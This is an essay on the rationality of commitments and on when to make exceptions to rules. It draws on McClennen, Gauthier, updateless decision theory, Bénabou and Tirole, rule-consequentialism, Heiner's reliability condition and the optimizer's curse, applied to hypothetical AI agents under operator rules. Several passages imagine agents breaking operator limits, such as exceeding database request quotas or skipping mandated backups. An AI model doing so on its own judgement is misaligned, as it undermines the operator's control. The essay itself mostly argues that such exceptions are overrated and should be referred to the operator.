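McClennen's alternative is resolute choice. A resolute agent that had good reason to adopt a plan carries it out without needing to be bound to it, even if another act would suit its preferences better at that moment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier both defend this by asking which way of deliberating serves an agent's concerns best overall. They count an act as rational if that way of deliberating leads to it. Someone who always picks the best available act never gets Kavka's million, so McClennen and Gauthier conclude that drinking the toxin is rational.

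Gauthier developed a version for dealings with other people, called constrained maximisation. A straightforward maximiser breaks an arrangement whenever it would gain by doing so. A constrained maximiser keeps to an arrangement that benefits everyone in it, provided it expects enough of the others to do the same. Gauthier argues that people can tell, at least imperfectly, which sort they are dealing with, and that they therefore let constrained maximisers into profitable arrangements and keep straightforward maximisers out.

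The desert case shows how dimly they need to see. Suppose the ride is worth 1,000 times the reward, and the driver judges correctly with probability p whether a traveller will pay. A traveller who would pay gets home with probability p and is then 999 better off, counting in units of the reward. A traveller who would refuse gets home only if the driver misjudges him, with probability 1 − p, and is then 1,000 better off. Being someone who pays is the better policy if

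999p > 1,000(1 − p)

which holds whenever p is above about 50.03%. A driver who does barely better than a coin toss is enough.

This argument is weaker for the shared database. If the other nine agents can't tell who sends extra requests, and would behave the same way whatever they thought, an agent gains nothing by being a constrained maximiser. It would need some other reason to keep to the limit, such as concern for the other agents or respect for the operator's authority.

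Parfit accepted that a disposition can benefit the person who has it, but denied that this makes the resulting acts rational. In one of his examples, which the encyclopedia retells, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, and tells the robber to shoot. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to leave. Parfit's view is that what the man said under the drug's influence was irrational, even though it was rational to take it. A defender of the standard view can likewise call drinking the toxin irrational, even if being disposed to drink it is beneficial. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers have not reached general agreement that drinking it is rational.

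They agree much more about temptations that come in small steps. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man attached to a device that sends electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never permanently turn it down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the highest ones are excruciating. Suppose he has resolved to stop at setting 10. Each further increase is a successful violation, since it earns him $10,000 and causes no added pain he can detect, but enough of them leave him with a life he finds unacceptable.

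Michael Bratman, a philosopher who studies planning, proposes that a rational planner should consider how he will see things when the plan ends, and should not change it in ways he will then regret. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman reply that the man needs no plan as long as he stops at a tolerable point. On both views, the success of one step is not a reason to take the next. Regret is a good guide for the man because he himself suffers in the end, but a poor one for the sender of an extra request, who may never have cause to regret gaining 4 minutes at other agents' expense.

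The philosopher Richard Holton focuses more on how temptation affects the agent's reasoning. He defines a resolution as an intention that someone forms to withstand later inclinations against it. Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions* quotes the argument that temptation often works "by corrupting one's judgement". A smoker who gives in has usually come to believe, for the moment, that one more cigarette would be fine. If she reconsiders her resolution at that point, temptation has already affected her judgement, so Holton thinks it can be rational for her not to reconsider.

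Critics doubt that this is enough. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023), a paper on rationally resisting temptation, asks why a further intention not to be swayed should hold out when temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid. Bales and Handfield (2021) point out that the same act can look rational given a person's current beliefs and desires but irrational given her resolution. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) takes a third approach, treating the tempted person as someone who disagrees with her own past judgement. The advantage is that she doesn't need to stop thinking. She can give the earlier judgement weight, as she might give weight to the view of a colleague who had considered the question in calmer circumstances.

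Refusing to reconsider can also be dangerous. In *The Importance of 'The Gap'*, Sherwin (2016) discusses the legal theorist Larry Alexander's "gap" between reasons to adopt a rule and reasons to follow it. On Bratman's theory, it can be rational to act on an earlier intention without reflecting again, but an agent loses that justification once it reflects and concludes that it ought to do something else. Sherwin therefore asks whether an agent may ignore evidence it already has, and recalls a shipowner described by the Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford. The shipowner had doubts about his ship and should have reconsidered whether to send it to sea. Instead he talked himself out of his doubts, partly because the ship had made many successful voyages, and sent it out with passengers on board. It sank.

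### Choosing the policy before the observation

A proposal from decision theory tries to keep commitments without any refusal to think. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, set it out in 2009 on the online forum LessWrong under the name updateless decision theory. An updateless agent asks which policy would have looked best before it observed anything, where a policy is a complete list of what to do in response to each possible observation. It then looks up what that policy prescribes for the observation that it has actually made. For each policy it calculates

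value of a policy = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome under that policy × value of the outcome)

using the probabilities it had at the start. With a perfectly perceptive driver, the policy of paying is worth 999 and the policy of refusing is worth 0, since it leaves the traveller in the desert. The updateless traveller gets home and pays. The same agent drinks the toxin, because a million dollars and a day of illness beat having neither.

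Such an agent still uses what it observes. Suppose the database is idle one hour in five, and extra requests sent in idle hours delay nobody. If none of the ten agents ever sends an extra request, each gains nothing. If all of them send one only in idle hours, each gains an average of 1 minute per hour (one-fifth of 5). If all of them send one every hour, each loses an average of 3 minutes per hour, because it gains 5 in idle hours and loses 5 in the other four-fifths. The best of these policies makes the agent's action depend on whether the database is idle. Kydland and Prescott likewise note in a footnote that planned decisions can be functions of what the policymaker observes. A commitment can therefore allow for new information, as long as someone anticipated that kind of information.

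Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to the forum, illustrated a drawback of the proposal with a coin toss. Someone reliable predicts how you would behave, then tosses a fair coin. On heads, you get $10,000 if you would have paid $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and they ask for the $100. Before the toss, the policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays, even though it knows that the coin has landed and that it will get nothing in return. Many people find this as hard to accept as drinking the toxin.

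Updateless reasoning also needs a starting set of possibilities that includes whatever the agent later observes. If something happens that nobody had considered, the agent has no planned response to it.

### When a lapse is evidence about the agent

An agent that profits from breaking a rule may learn little about the rule but a good deal about itself. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued that people keep personal rules, such as a ban on smoking, by treating each choice as a precedent. Someone who gives in today has reason to expect to give in tomorrow. Smoking one cigarette then puts all the later choices at stake, which makes it much harder to justify than it would be on its own.

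*Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) describes an experiment by Kirby and Guastello that supports the idea. The experimenters first found, for each participant, a sum of money today that the participant preferred to a larger sum in six days, even though the participant preferred the larger sum when both payments were further off. They then offered the same choice again, but told participants that it would be repeated in 10, 20, 30 and 40 days and that they could choose differently each time. Now 33% decided to wait for the larger sum. When the experimenters also suggested that the first choice was the best indication of the later ones, 46% waited, though the sample was too small to establish a difference between the two groups.

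Bénabou and Tirole turn Ainslie's idea into a mathematical model. In their model, a person does not know how strong his will is. He finds out during a craving, but afterwards he can recall only what he did, not how the craving felt. So he has to infer the strength of his will from his actions.

For example, suppose a smoker faces two weekends. On each, smoking without trying to abstain is worth 3 to him. Trying and giving in by the afternoon is worth 4, because some restraint is better than none. Holding out brings later benefits worth 16, but he has to endure a craving that he would rate at 6 in a calm moment. During the craving, he rates it at 10 if he is strong-willed and 12.5 if he is weak-willed. Holding out is then worth 6 to the strong-willed smoker (16 − 10), so he holds out. It is worth only 3.5 to the weak-willed one (16 − 12.5), so he gives in if he considers only this weekend.

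The second weekend changes the calculation. Smoking at once is worth only 3 but feels like 5 when the moment comes, so the smoker will try to abstain again only if he thinks he has a fair chance of holding out. If he remembers a lapse and concludes that he is weak-willed, he won't try, and he will get 3 instead of 4. A lapse now would lose him an extra 1 later, which is more than the 0.5 by which he preferred giving in, so he holds out. If he expected to forget a lapse more than half the time, the expected loss would drop below 0.5 and he would smoke. Bénabou and Tirole cite Ainslie's report that patients who keep a written record of their impulsive behaviour have fewer lapses.

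The smoker's question also applies to an agent that has broken someone else's rule. Suppose an agent with poor judgement breaks a sound rule on half the occasions when it would profit, and one with good judgement does so on a tenth of them. One such breach favours the hypothesis of poor judgement by a likelihood ratio of 5. The same breach of the database limit, recorded simply as profitable, has a ratio of 1 on whether the limit is sound. The agent should sometimes come away from a success with less confidence in itself and unchanged confidence in the rule. (For a learner that just averages its payoffs, a profitable lapse really is a precedent, though the learner forms no opinion of itself.)

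In the second half of their paper, Bénabou and Tirole ask when a personal rule can allow exceptions. They assume that holding out is unusually hard on some days. The best rule is often a flexible one that lets the person give in only on those days. A person with enough confidence in his willpower can sustain it if he can tell afterwards whether a lapse had a good excuse. If he can always invent an excuse and never check it, the flexible rule breaks down. He then gives in on some easy days, or holds out on some hard days when he shouldn't, or both.

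A strict rule has drawbacks too. Under what Bénabou and Tirole call a compulsive rule, a strong-willed person holds out even on hard days, only to prove to himself that he isn't weak, and a weak-willed person gets no benefit from the rule. They use this to explain misers, workaholics and anorexia. Outside control doesn't avoid the difficulty, because someone whom others have always forced to behave has learned nothing about his own willpower. In the model, this can make him less likely to test it once he is free. Similarly, if an agent has kept a rule only because its software blocked every breach, nobody can judge from its record how it would behave without the block.

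### Temptation or information?

The cases suggest that when an agent sees a benefit in breaking a rule, it should ask whether the rule's author would have written a different rule if she had known at the start what the agent knows now. The table applies this test to the standard cases, with some hypothetical new information in the last column.

| Case | What the author foresaw | News that would have changed the rule |
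|---|---|---|
| Ulysses | The song makes him want to go to the Sirens | The ship is on fire |
| The traveller | He is home, and paying brings him nothing more | His family has already paid the driver |
| The toxin | The money is already in the bank | The toxin would kill him because of an allergy |
| Stable prices | People expect no inflation, so a surprise would lower unemployment | The official price index is badly wrong |
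| The shared database | An extra request nets its sender 4 minutes | The operator has doubled the capacity |

An observation can surprise the agent without being evidence against the rule, so surprise would be a simpler test but would give wrong answers. Ulysses may find the Sirens' song ten times as alluring as he had imagined, but if he had known this beforehand, he would have asked to be tied more securely.

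The test is harder to apply when the rule's author foresaw an exception and deliberately left it out. The operator may know that the database is idle one hour in five and still set a flat limit, because she cannot check afterwards which hours the agents judged to be idle. Bénabou and Tirole's result about unverifiable excuses gives her a reason to do so. An agent that finds an idle hour has then learned something about that hour, but nothing that would have changed the rule. Often the agent cannot tell from the wording whether the operator overlooked the exception or rejected it, and the quickest way to find out is to ask her.

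The agent may also misjudge whether its case is an exception. If Holton is right, temptation makes people believe that their case is special. Suppose that only one of 100 tempting situations contains real news, which the agent always recognises, but that temptation produces the same conviction in 10 of the other 99. The agent will then be convinced 11 times, equally sure each time, and right only once. Holton applies this worry to morality in *We don't torture* (2017). Both President Bush and President Obama used the title sentence, and Obama meant it as a resolve. On this account, such resolutions help people overcome the rationalisations that temptation produces. A flat "we don't" also leaves little room for the argument that breaking the rule would work this time.

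So it makes sense for someone other than the tempted agent to decide. Ulysses gave the decision to his crew and plugged their ears with wax so that the song couldn't affect them, but the wax would also have kept them from hearing him warn of a fire on the ship. A better judge is free of the temptation and can still hear the argument. The operator of the shared database comes close, because she gains nothing from an extra request and can read all ten agents' records.

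A delay can help separate temptation from good reasons to break a rule, without anyone having to judge which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who keeps spending the money she means to save for retirement. She can join a scheme that puts part of her pay into a fund and requires a month's notice to leave. A wish to spend the money on a small indulgence will probably pass within the month, but a real change in her circumstances will remain. The same waiting period would be useless on a burning ship, so delay suits cases where the response to new information can wait.

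Neither remedy works well when the person with authority over the rule is also tempted to break it. The government Kydland and Prescott describe sets the policy on prices and gains from departing from it. It can call a breach an amendment, but the public has seen that it benefits from surprising them, so they will expect more inflation anyway.

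## When should an agent make its own exceptions?

An agent can usually ask the operator about an unusual case, but sometimes the operator is asleep and the decision is urgent. Suppose a server starts corrupting files at three in the morning, destroying 100 minutes of other people's work every minute. A restart will stop this, but the rule requires a backup first, which would let the damage continue for another 10 minutes. The agent has to decide alone whether to make an exception.

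Philosophers have discussed such decisions mostly within consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge acts, rules and practices only by how good their consequences are.

### What makes an act right, and how to decide

Act-consequentialists apply this standard to each act, and call an act wrong if some alternative would have had better results. Rule-consequentialists apply the standard to rules, and call an act wrong if the rules with the best consequences forbid it. *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), Brad Hooker's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, names George Berkeley as arguably the first rule-consequentialist. Berkeley wrote in 1712 that the good of mankind should guide people when they frame the rules, but that the rule itself should guide them in everyday life.

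If skipping a backup saved 10 minutes and did no harm, an act-consequentialist who goes by actual results has to call the skip right. A rule-consequentialist calls it wrong if the backup rule is one of the best rules.

Act-consequentialists will probably still give the agent the same advice. A test of whether an act was right is different from a method for deciding what to do, and Hooker reports that consequentialists almost never recommend deciding by calculating the consequences of each option. Most act-consequentialists tell people to follow familiar rules, such as keeping promises, because doing so achieves more good over time. They could say that the agent did the right thing when it skipped the backup but chose by a bad method. A good result can therefore show that a breach was right without giving the agent any reason to decide the same way again.

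### Why not calculate each time?

Hooker gives four reasons against calculating consequences case by case. The agent often doesn't know what they would be. Finding out can take more time or effort than it saves, as when an agent spends 15 minutes inspecting disks to avoid a 10-minute backup. Even with all the facts, the agent may get the calculation wrong, especially if it is in a hurry or has something to gain. And people who know that it calculates every time may stop trusting it, since it will break a promise whenever it has convinced itself that doing so is best.

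Philosophers dispute the point about trust. Harsanyi and others argued that trust would break down in a society of calculating agents, while Peter Singer and David Lewis argued that it would not. A calculating agent can count lost trust among the consequences. The other three reasons concern the agent's limitations, so they matter less when the agent has good evidence and plenty of time.

### Rule worship, collapse and incoherence

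Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, asks what someone who is neither rushed nor biased should do about a rule that gives the best results in 99% of cases. Following the rule is an extremely good bet for anyone who is rushed or biased. But if we have worked out the consequences, have complete faith in our impartiality, and know that breaking the rule this time will prevent avoidable misery, Smart calls it "superstitious rule-worship" to obey the rule anyway. He compares this to sailors with an almanac that gives their position correctly 99% of the time, who would be foolish to rely on it after making a direct calculation that they were sure was right.

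Few calculations are that certain, and Smart accepts that sailors should stick to the almanac if they are likely enough to make arithmetic mistakes. Suppose a navigator gets the long calculation right 95 times in 100, and her errors are independent of the almanac's. When she and the almanac disagree, the almanac is about five times as likely to be right. Smart also thinks that a man considering divorce would probably do better to trust conventional morality, because he will exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children.

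Hooker replies to the charge of rule worship that the best set of rules includes one requiring people to prevent disasters, even if they have to break other rules to do it. This rule applies only when a great deal is at stake, so it doesn't permit breaking other rules for small gains. Hooker admits that it is unclear what counts as a disaster, and that the answer may depend on whether preventing it means telling a lie or physically harming an innocent person.

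Critics have asked why the exceptions should stop at disasters. Whenever stealing gives a better result than not stealing, "don't steal, except in cases like this one" looks like a better rule than "don't steal". If we add every such exception, rule-consequentialism will require exactly the same acts as act-consequentialism and become a needlessly complicated version of it.

Hooker replies that we should compare rules by what happens when a society teaches and accepts them. Each added exception gives people another way to rationalize stealing and makes everyone else less confident that their property is safe. Complicated rules are also harder to teach. In one of Hooker's examples, a simple code has a value of n once people accept it, and a more demanding code has a value of n + 5. Teaching the codes subtracts 1 and 7 respectively, so the simple code is better overall, at n − 1 against n −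 2. A computer program can easily store a thousand exceptions, so for a program the reply depends on temptation and lost confidence. Those are smaller problems if anyone can check whether an exception applies.

Critics also called it incoherent to choose rules for their good consequences and then forbid an act that would have the best consequences. Hooker answers that rule-consequentialists claim only that we should select rules by their consequences and that these rules determine which acts are wrong. Neither claim commits them to maximising the good in every case. Hooker concedes that this answer is less convincing for people who became rule-consequentialists because they wanted the best consequences overall. The operator of the servers is in a similar position, since she adopted the backup rule to protect people's work. If an agent could reliably tell when a backup does more harm than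 good, she would have little reason to insist on one.

### Can anyone know that a case is an exception?

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore (not the Moore who wrote *Three Concepts of Rules*) thought that nobody could. In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of the 1903 book *Principia Ethica*, Moore accepts that breaking a useful rule will sometimes be the best thing to do. Section 99 then asks whether an individual can ever be justified in assuming that his own case is one of these. The argument runs as follows:

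1. Keeping the rule is useful in a large majority of cases, so breaking it in any particular case is probably wrong.
2. People know so little about the effects of a particular act, and about how good or bad those effects are, that their own judgement can hardly outweigh this probability.
3. Someone who is thinking of breaking a rule usually wants something that the breach would bring, so his judgement is also biased.
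4. Therefore, although exceptions exist, "we can never know which those cases are", and we ought never to break the rule.

If a rule is right in most cases, that sets only a starting probability that it is right in this one. Suppose the rule is right in 99 cases out of 100, so the odds that this case is an exception are 1 to 99. If the agent then observes something 1,000 times as probable in an exceptional case as in an ordinary one, the odds become about 10 to 1 in favour of an exception. Strong enough evidence about the case can outweigh any majority, so Moore's "never" has to rest on his points about ignorance and bias. Those points are believable for a person who wants to lie to get out of trouble, but much less so for a driver who crosses a solid white line to avoid hitting a child.

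Moore also counts cases without considering how much is at stake in each, which gives the wrong answer for backups. If one restart in 100 fails, a backup is useful only once in 100 restarts. Under a majority count, the operator should adopt a rule against backups, and no agent could ever justify taking one.

Moore's advice never to break a rule covers only rules that are both generally useful and generally practised. If a rule would be useful but hardly anyone keeps it, Moore makes no universal recommendation, because the benefit of keeping a rule usually depends on other people keeping it too. For example, where some kinds of theft are normal, it is very doubtful that one person does any good by refraining. If everyone follows a bad rule, Moore still sees a strong probability in favour of conforming, but doesn't claim that this always outweighs the individual's judgement. An agent that doubts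 whether a rule is useful therefore can't resolve that doubt with Moore's argument, which assumes the rule is useful.

Moore also warns that, even when someone can see clearly that breaking a rule would be beneficial, other people will notice how the breach resembles ordinary ones and overlook the circumstances that justified it. The person who breaks the rule, having once approved of a generally wrong action, is also more likely to approve of it again when the justification is missing. Suppose a justified exception gains 10 minutes and an unjustified one loses 50. If one justified exception in five leads to a single unjustified one, the losses cancel out the gains. An agent that learns by repeating what worked is especially prone to this if it records that it skipped a backup and got a good result, but not why it skipped the backup.

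### Heiner's reliability condition

The economist Ronald Heiner devised a test that allows exceptions for some agents and rules them out for others. It comes from the theory in Heiner (1983), *The Origin of Predictable Behavior*, and Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, gives a short derivation. The test asks whether an agent is better off with a certain action among its options, given how well it can tell when to use it. Here the action is making an exception to a rule, and an exception is "right" if it turns out better than keeping the rule. The condition uses five quantities:

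- π is the probability that an exception is right in a given case.
- r is the probability that the agent makes an exception when it is right.
- w is the probability that the agent makes an exception when it is wrong.
- g is the gain from a right exception, compared with keeping the rule.
- ℓ is the loss from a wrong exception, compared with keeping the rule.

Right exceptions add πrg per case on average, because a fraction π of cases call for one, the agent makes it with probability r, and it then gains g. Wrong exceptions subtract (1 − π)wℓ in the same way. The agent does better with exceptions than without them if

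πrg − (1 − π)wℓ > 0

Moving the second term to the right and dividing both sides by πwg gives the reliability condition:

r/w > [(1 − π)/π](ℓ/g)

Heiner calls the left side the reliability ratio and the right side the tolerance limit.

Suppose an exception is right in 10% of cases, saves 10 minutes when it is right and loses 50 minutes when it is wrong. The tolerance limit is (0.9/0.1) × (50/10) = 9 × 5 = 45. The agent must be more than 45 times as likely to make an exception when one is right as when one is wrong. The table shows how three agents would do over 1,000 cases, of which 100 call for an exception.

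| r | w | r/w | Right exceptions | Wrong exceptions | Net result in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 90 | 9 | +450 |
| 90% | 2% | 45 | 90 | 18 | 0 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 80 | 90 | −3,700 |

The agent in the last row would have saved 3,700 minutes by never making an exception, even though it makes eight out of ten of the exceptions it should and wrongly breaks the rule in only one out of ten other cases.

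The reliability ratio is a likelihood ratio that measures how strongly the agent's decision to break the rule supports the hypothesis that breaking it is right. In the example, the odds that breaking the rule is right start at 1 to 9. A ratio of 45 raises them to 5 to 1, where a possible gain of 10 balances a possible loss of 50. In the condition, π reflects Moore's majority of cases, r/w reflects ignorance and bias, and ℓ/g reflects the stakes, which Moore left out.

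Skipping the backup is right when the restart succeeds, which happens 99 times in 100. Skipping saves 10 minutes if the restart succeeds and loses 4,990 minutes if it fails, so the tolerance limit is about 5. If the agent can't tell which restarts are about to fail, its ratio is 1, which is below the limit, so it should never skip the backup.

The agent may still pass the test for a narrower kind of exception. In the earlier example, nine restarts in ten are routine and the rest follow a hardware change. Skipping the backup gains 5 minutes on average before a routine restart and loses about 445 when the restart follows a hardware change. For skipping to save time overall, the agent needs to be about 10 times as likely to skip before a routine restart as after a hardware change. It can easily do that by reading the maintenance log, though it would first have to know how often each kind of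 restart fails.

Heiner expected agents to become less reliable as their surroundings become harder to predict, and therefore to do better with fewer options. Langlois illustrates this with a game in which an agent earns 3 for matching another player's move and 0 for failing to match it, but can instead choose a generic move that always earns 2. Trying to match is better only if the agent succeeds more than two-thirds of the time. A backup is like the generic move, because it takes 10 minutes every time and works whether or not the restart was going to fail. So an agent's own exceptions may be least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, which are also where a rule is most likely to fit badly.

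### Why an agent overrates its own exceptions

To apply Heiner's condition to itself, an agent has to estimate its own reliability, and hidden failures will make that estimate too high. Suppose that in the 1,000 cases above, an agent makes 90 right exceptions and 90 wrong ones, losing 3,600 minutes overall. It notices only one loss in ten, and it counts each of the other wrong exceptions as a gain of 10 minutes. It therefore records 171 successes and 9 failures, for an apparent gain of 1,260 minutes. Its apparent success rate is 95%, above the 83% the example requires, but its true rate is 50%. The agent couldn't learn how reliable it is unless someone followed up the exceptions that looked fine.

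Even an agent with unbiased estimates should expect the exceptions it picks to turn out worse than it estimated. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, explains a result that the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler published in 2006. If three options are all worth zero, and someone estimates their values with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average. Someone who chooses that option should therefore expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With ten options, the expected disappointment rises to 1.54. This happens because the highest estimate is likely to be one whose error was positive.

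The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's. Its true value is no higher than the best option's, so it is overestimated by at least as much. The best option's overestimate averages zero, so the chosen option's overestimate averages zero or more.

Suppose breaking a certain rule always takes 5 minutes longer than following it, and the agent's estimates of the time saved have errors with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. If the agent looks through ten cases and breaks the rule in the most promising one, it will expect to save about 10 minutes but will actually lose 5. If it breaks the rule whenever it expects to save time, it will do so in about 31% of cases, expecting to save 6.4 minutes on average and losing 5 each time.

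The problem is smaller when the options really differ a lot. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty numbers in the original article but left this finding unchanged. If making an exception is far better than complying, an agent that makes one is probably not being misled by errors in its estimates.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior beliefs about options of that kind. Suppose exceptions to a rule lose 5 minutes on average, and their true values vary around that average with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. If the agent's estimation errors have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, it should move only a fifth of the way from the average towards its estimate, because 5² / (5² + 10²) = 0.2. It should treat an exception that looks 10 minutes better than complying as 2 minutes worse. An exception would have to look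 more than 20 minutes better to be worth making.

Ben-Haim asks where these prior probabilities would come from. One source is the record of many similar decisions. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of an overlapping paper, notes that both papers used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can jointly estimate the typical value of a group of options and the value of each option. An operator who has followed up on many agents' exceptions could supply the typical value that a single agent lacks.

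### When a rule and its breach are both right

An operator may be right to forbid exceptions even to an agent that passes Heiner's test. Suppose she has 100 agents. One is like the agent in the first row of the table, which gains 450 minutes by making exceptions, and the other 99 are like the one in the last row, which loses 3,700. If she can't tell them apart, she would lose about 366,000 minutes by allowing exceptions, so she should forbid them, even though the one reliable agent would do better by breaking the rule.

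This is the gap between reasons to adopt a rule and reasons to follow it, which Alexander, in *The Gap*, traces to human fallibility. People will often do better by following blunt rules that are easy to apply and monitor than by trying to serve the rules' aims directly. Rulemakers also make mistakes, but it would be worse if nobody treated their decisions as final. Alexander argues that fallible people may still be better at writing rules than at making exceptions, because a rulemaker may have more expertise, or may be better placed to estimate consequences than someone in the middle of a particular case.

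Those in authority may therefore be right to punish someone who was right to break a rule. Smart describes a man who promises a dying friend on a desert island to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. Nobody else knows of the promise, and after his rescue he gives the money to a hospital, which can do more good with it. Smart thinks this is the most rational thing for him to do, and that it would also be most rational for others to condemn him if they found out. Moore likewise approves of punishing someone whose breach was right, because leniency would encourage breaches that are wrong.

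Alexander points out that people find it hard to punish someone for doing what they admit was correct. One way around this is to announce that every breach will be punished, then secretly spare those who had good reasons. This works only while nobody finds out, and an agent that learns from results will begin to find out the first time it goes unpunished for a justified breach.

The gap doesn't justify any particular agent in breaking the rule. Each of the 99 unreliable agents may also believe it is the reliable one, and if most of its failures are hidden, its records will support that belief.

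### Should a rule carry extra weight?

An agent could count the value of having a rule as one consideration among many, and then do whatever seems best overall. Schauer calls this rule-sensitive particularism, but for law he proposes treating rules as presumptions. An agent that treats rules this way gives each rule a fixed weight in advance, and breaks it only if the reasons for doing so outweigh the reasons against by more than that weight.

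Alexander objects that the two methods sometimes conflict, and that the presumption then gives the wrong answer. Suppose the reasons for breaking the rule outweigh the reasons against it, even after the agent counts the damage to the rule, but the difference is smaller than the fixed weight. Under the presumption, the agent must obey even though it has more reason to disobey.

Schauer, in *The Rules of Jurisprudence*, agrees that the gap can't be closed, and defends the fixed weight as a correction for agents who undervalue rules. Someone who breaks a rule in secret will tend to think the breach can't encourage further breaches. If she knows she regularly underestimates this danger, she can decide in advance to give the rule the same weight every time, even when the reasons for it seem absent. For example, suppose each breach wastes 30 minutes by leading to further breaches, but the agent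 always estimates the loss at 5. If it weighs each case separately, it will break the rule to gain 12 minutes, which a fixed weight of 30 would prevent.

The weight can also be very large. Schauer imagines telling a decision-maker to follow the rules except when doing so would lead to moral horrors like those behind the Nuremberg trials. Ordinarily, the decision-maker would behave exactly as if the rules had no exceptions.

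Alexander's objection is sound if the agent has weighed the reasons correctly, but the optimizer's curse makes that unlikely. With the earlier figures, an exception that appears to gain 12 minutes has an expected loss of 1.6 minutes, so the agent has most reason to obey the rule. This defence justifies giving the rule only as much extra weight as the agent's errors require. Once the agent has corrected its estimates, giving the rule extra weight for the same errors would count them twice.

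### Reasons that exclude other reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that rules do more than add to the reasons for or against an act. *Why You Should Be A Law-Abiding Anarchist (Except When You Shouldn't)* (Hurd, 2005) describes his claim that laws can create second-order reasons, which he called exclusionary reasons. These make it rational not to act on the balance of first-order reasons, the ordinary considerations for and against an act, such as the 10 minutes saved by skipping a backup. If the backup rule excludes the agent's own convenience, then saving it 1,000 minutes counts for no more than saving it 10. A reason that the rule doesn't exclude, such as a fire, still counts in full.

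Hurd rejects this. She lists many good reasons to do what rules require, including the risk of being wrong, the example one sets, the need to coordinate and other people's reliance on one's compliance. But if the reasons for breaking a rule outweigh all of these together, she thinks breaking it matters no more than breaking a stick. She acknowledges the standard objection that people who re-examine rules every time will break them too often, through poor judgement or weak will.

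She replies that people can't simply decide to ignore what they know. Ulysses needed ropes because willpower alone wouldn't shut out temptation. She recommends changing one's circumstances instead, and says she lets someone else drive whenever she can so that she can't second-guess the speed limit. Defenders of resolute choice have more confidence in willpower.

Heiner's condition can be used to decide which reasons an agent should exclude. If the exceptions it makes for a certain kind of reason don't meet the condition, the agent will do better to ignore reasons of that kind, however convincing one seems at the time. The maintenance agent should ignore its impression that a restart is safe, because it has that impression no more often before restarts that succeed than before those that fail.

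The alarm at three in the morning, by contrast, justifies an exception. If the alarm is genuine, restarting without a backup saves 1,000 minutes of other people's work and 10 minutes of the agent's time. Failed restarts lose 50 minutes on average, so the net gain is 960. If the alarm is false, the exception loses 40 minutes on average. Even if only one such alarm in ten is genuine, the tolerance limit is 9 × (40/960), or about 0.4. An agent that can't tell genuine alarms from false ones has a ratio of 1, so it passes the test and should restart the server at once. It should tell the operator what it did and, if such alarms are common, ask her to amend the rule.

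## What does a rule's survival tell an agent that cannot see its purpose?

So far the maintenance agent has known why its operator wants backups, but many rules come without a stated reason. Suppose the agent inherits a list of instructions from its predecessor, and one is to restart server 7 after the other nine. Nobody recorded why. One night the agent restarts server 7 first, finishes 10 minutes early, and nothing goes wrong.

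The English writer Chesterton, in *The Thing* (1929), imagines a fence across a road. A reformer says, "I don't see the use of this; let us clear it away." A more intelligent reformer tells him to go away and think, and says he might let him destroy the fence once he can explain its use. People now call this principle Chesterton's fence.

Chesterton's principle requires anyone who wants to remove a rule to explain its purpose first, but it doesn't require them to keep a rule whose purpose is bad or out of date. Suppose the agent discovers that server 7 used to hold the passwords for the other nine, and that the operator moved them last year. The agent has then met the requirement and can propose dropping the rule.

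The agent doesn't learn why a rule exists by breaking it successfully. Someone who climbs over a fence one afternoon and sees no bull still doesn't know why the fence is there. Because the agent doesn't know what harm the rule prevents, it doesn't know where to look for that harm or how long to wait for it.

### The argument in probabilities

The agent has two pieces of evidence about the rule, apart from its own breach: the rule still exists, and the agent sees no purpose in it. It should compare how probable this combination is if the rule has a function and if it has none:

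likelihood ratio = (chance that a useful rule survives × chance that the agent misses its purpose) / (chance that a useless rule survives × chance that the agent sees no purpose in it)

Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the rules people add to the list have a function. Some years later, 80% of the useful rules and 20% of the useless ones are still on it. The agent misses the purpose of a useful rule 30% of the time. It sees no purpose in 90% of useless rules and imagines one in the other 10%. The likelihood ratio is (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.9), or about 1.33, so the probability that the rule about server 7 has a function rises from 50% to 57%. The table shows how the result changes with other invented figures.

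| Situation | Useful rules: survive, purpose missed | Useless rules: survive, no purpose seen | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 80%, 30% | 20%, 90% | 1.33 | 57% |
| The agent is new and misses most purposes | 80%, 80% | 20%, 90% | 3.56 | 78% |
| The agent knows the servers well | 80%, 5% | 20%, 90% | 0.22 | 18% |
| Nobody ever removes useless rules | 80%, 30% | 80%, 90% | 0.33 | 25% |

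In every row, the agent's failure to see a purpose is evidence against the rule, because it happens more often with useless rules than with useful ones. This evidence is weak if the agent is new and strong if the agent would almost certainly have spotted any purpose the rule had. The only evidence for keeping the rule is its survival, which doesn't count in the rule's favor if useless rules survive as often as useful ones.

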